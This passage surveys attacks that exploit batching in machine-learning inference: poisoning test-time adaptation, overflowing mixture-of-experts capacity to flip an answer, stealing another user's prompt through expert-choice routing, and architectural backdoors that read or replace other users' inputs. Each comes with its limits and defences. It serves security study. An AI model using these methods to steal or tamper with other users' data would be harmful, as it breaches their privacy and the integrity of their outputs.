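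The experiments don't show how much protection comes from hiding the benign inputs, because Su and colleagues changed the attack loss, the image limits and the success measure along with the attacker's knowledge. Their attack also mainly aims to corrupt the parameters over time, while DIA shifts the statistics of one batch. A low average error doesn't rule out a targeted attack on a single image by someone who can see the batch.

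Su and colleagues then added defences to simple entropy minimisation, one after another. The first row is the same as TENT in the table above.

| Defences | Error, low-entropy attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Reject uncertain predictions | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| The same, with data augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| The same, with a moving average of the parameters | 20.2% | 19.8% |

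With all three, the error was almost the same as for TENT without an attack. Rejecting uncertain predictions did little on its own against the low-entropy attack. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that DIA's malicious images tend to have confident predictions. Those images still made up at least 15% of a batch after filtering, compared with 20% before. Filtering also relies on the model's output for an image, and by then the image has already affected the batch statistics used to compute that output.

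### Shared capacity in mixture-of-experts models

In a language model, one input in a batch can affect the output for another even if the model doesn't adapt to the batch. Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch. If one user's tokens reach that limit, another user's tokens may have to skip the expert.

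With $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ experts per token, an even split gives each expert $kBT/n$ tokens. The limit is this share times a slack factor $C$. For eight prompts of 12 tokens, eight experts and two experts per token, the even share is 24, and a slack factor of 1.6 gives a limit of 38.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated an attack in this setting. They used Mixtral-8×7B, and the target prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch, placed the target last and could see the model's output for it. A random search over the attacker's tokens filled one expert after 60 iterations. One of the target's tokens then didn't reach that expert, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

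Hayes and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say the practical risk is unclear. The attack failed when the slack was 2 or more, and when the target came first in the batch. The same malicious prompts changed the answer to one of the two other sums they tried. They suggest randomising the order of the prompts, allowing more slack, or choosing experts at random in proportion to the router's scores. Each defence stopped their random search, but none guarantees protection against a better search.

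Removing the limit guarantees that one user's tokens can't crowd out another's, but it uses more memory and is somewhat less efficient. The attack failed on Mixtral's default implementation, which has no limit, and Hayes and colleagues had to add one to make the model vulnerable. However, one model's default doesn't show how services in general are configured, and Hayes and colleagues describe the vulnerable routing method as common in training and deployment.

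Expert-choice routing can't remove the limit, because each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so competition between inputs is part of the method. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) uses this competition to read another user's prompt. The attacker guesses the next token of the prompt and arranges the batch so that an expert has one place left. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the real one tie for that place, and their order in the batch decides which gets it. Swapping the order then changes the output for the attacker's own input, which confirms the guess.

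The attack by Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, but the attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the positions in the batch and repeated access to the same victim prompt. They also used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its routing method, rounded the router's weights to produce ties and restricted guesses to lowercase letters and the space. Making each expert choose separately among each user's tokens would remove the leak between users.

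### Dependence that an attacker builds in

A model that should keep inputs separate can also have a hidden link between them. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) considers an attacker who can alter the model's architecture before someone else deploys it. The altered model lets the attacker's input read or replace the inputs and outputs of other users in the same batch. The attacker doesn't need to know the other inputs in advance, because the model passes on their data.

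Küchler and Petrov propose a defence that traces how information flows through the model's computation graph and proves that no user's input can affect another's output. This proof is stronger than the four-evaluation check for coupling, which can miss a link that only particular inputs activate. The defence can't certify a model that computes normalisation statistics or assigns expert capacity across users, because those models mix inputs by design. An operator can still use such a model by giving each user a separate batch, so that malicious inputs affect only the person who sent them. These batches are often smaller, which wastes hardware and makes the statistics for adaptation less reliable.
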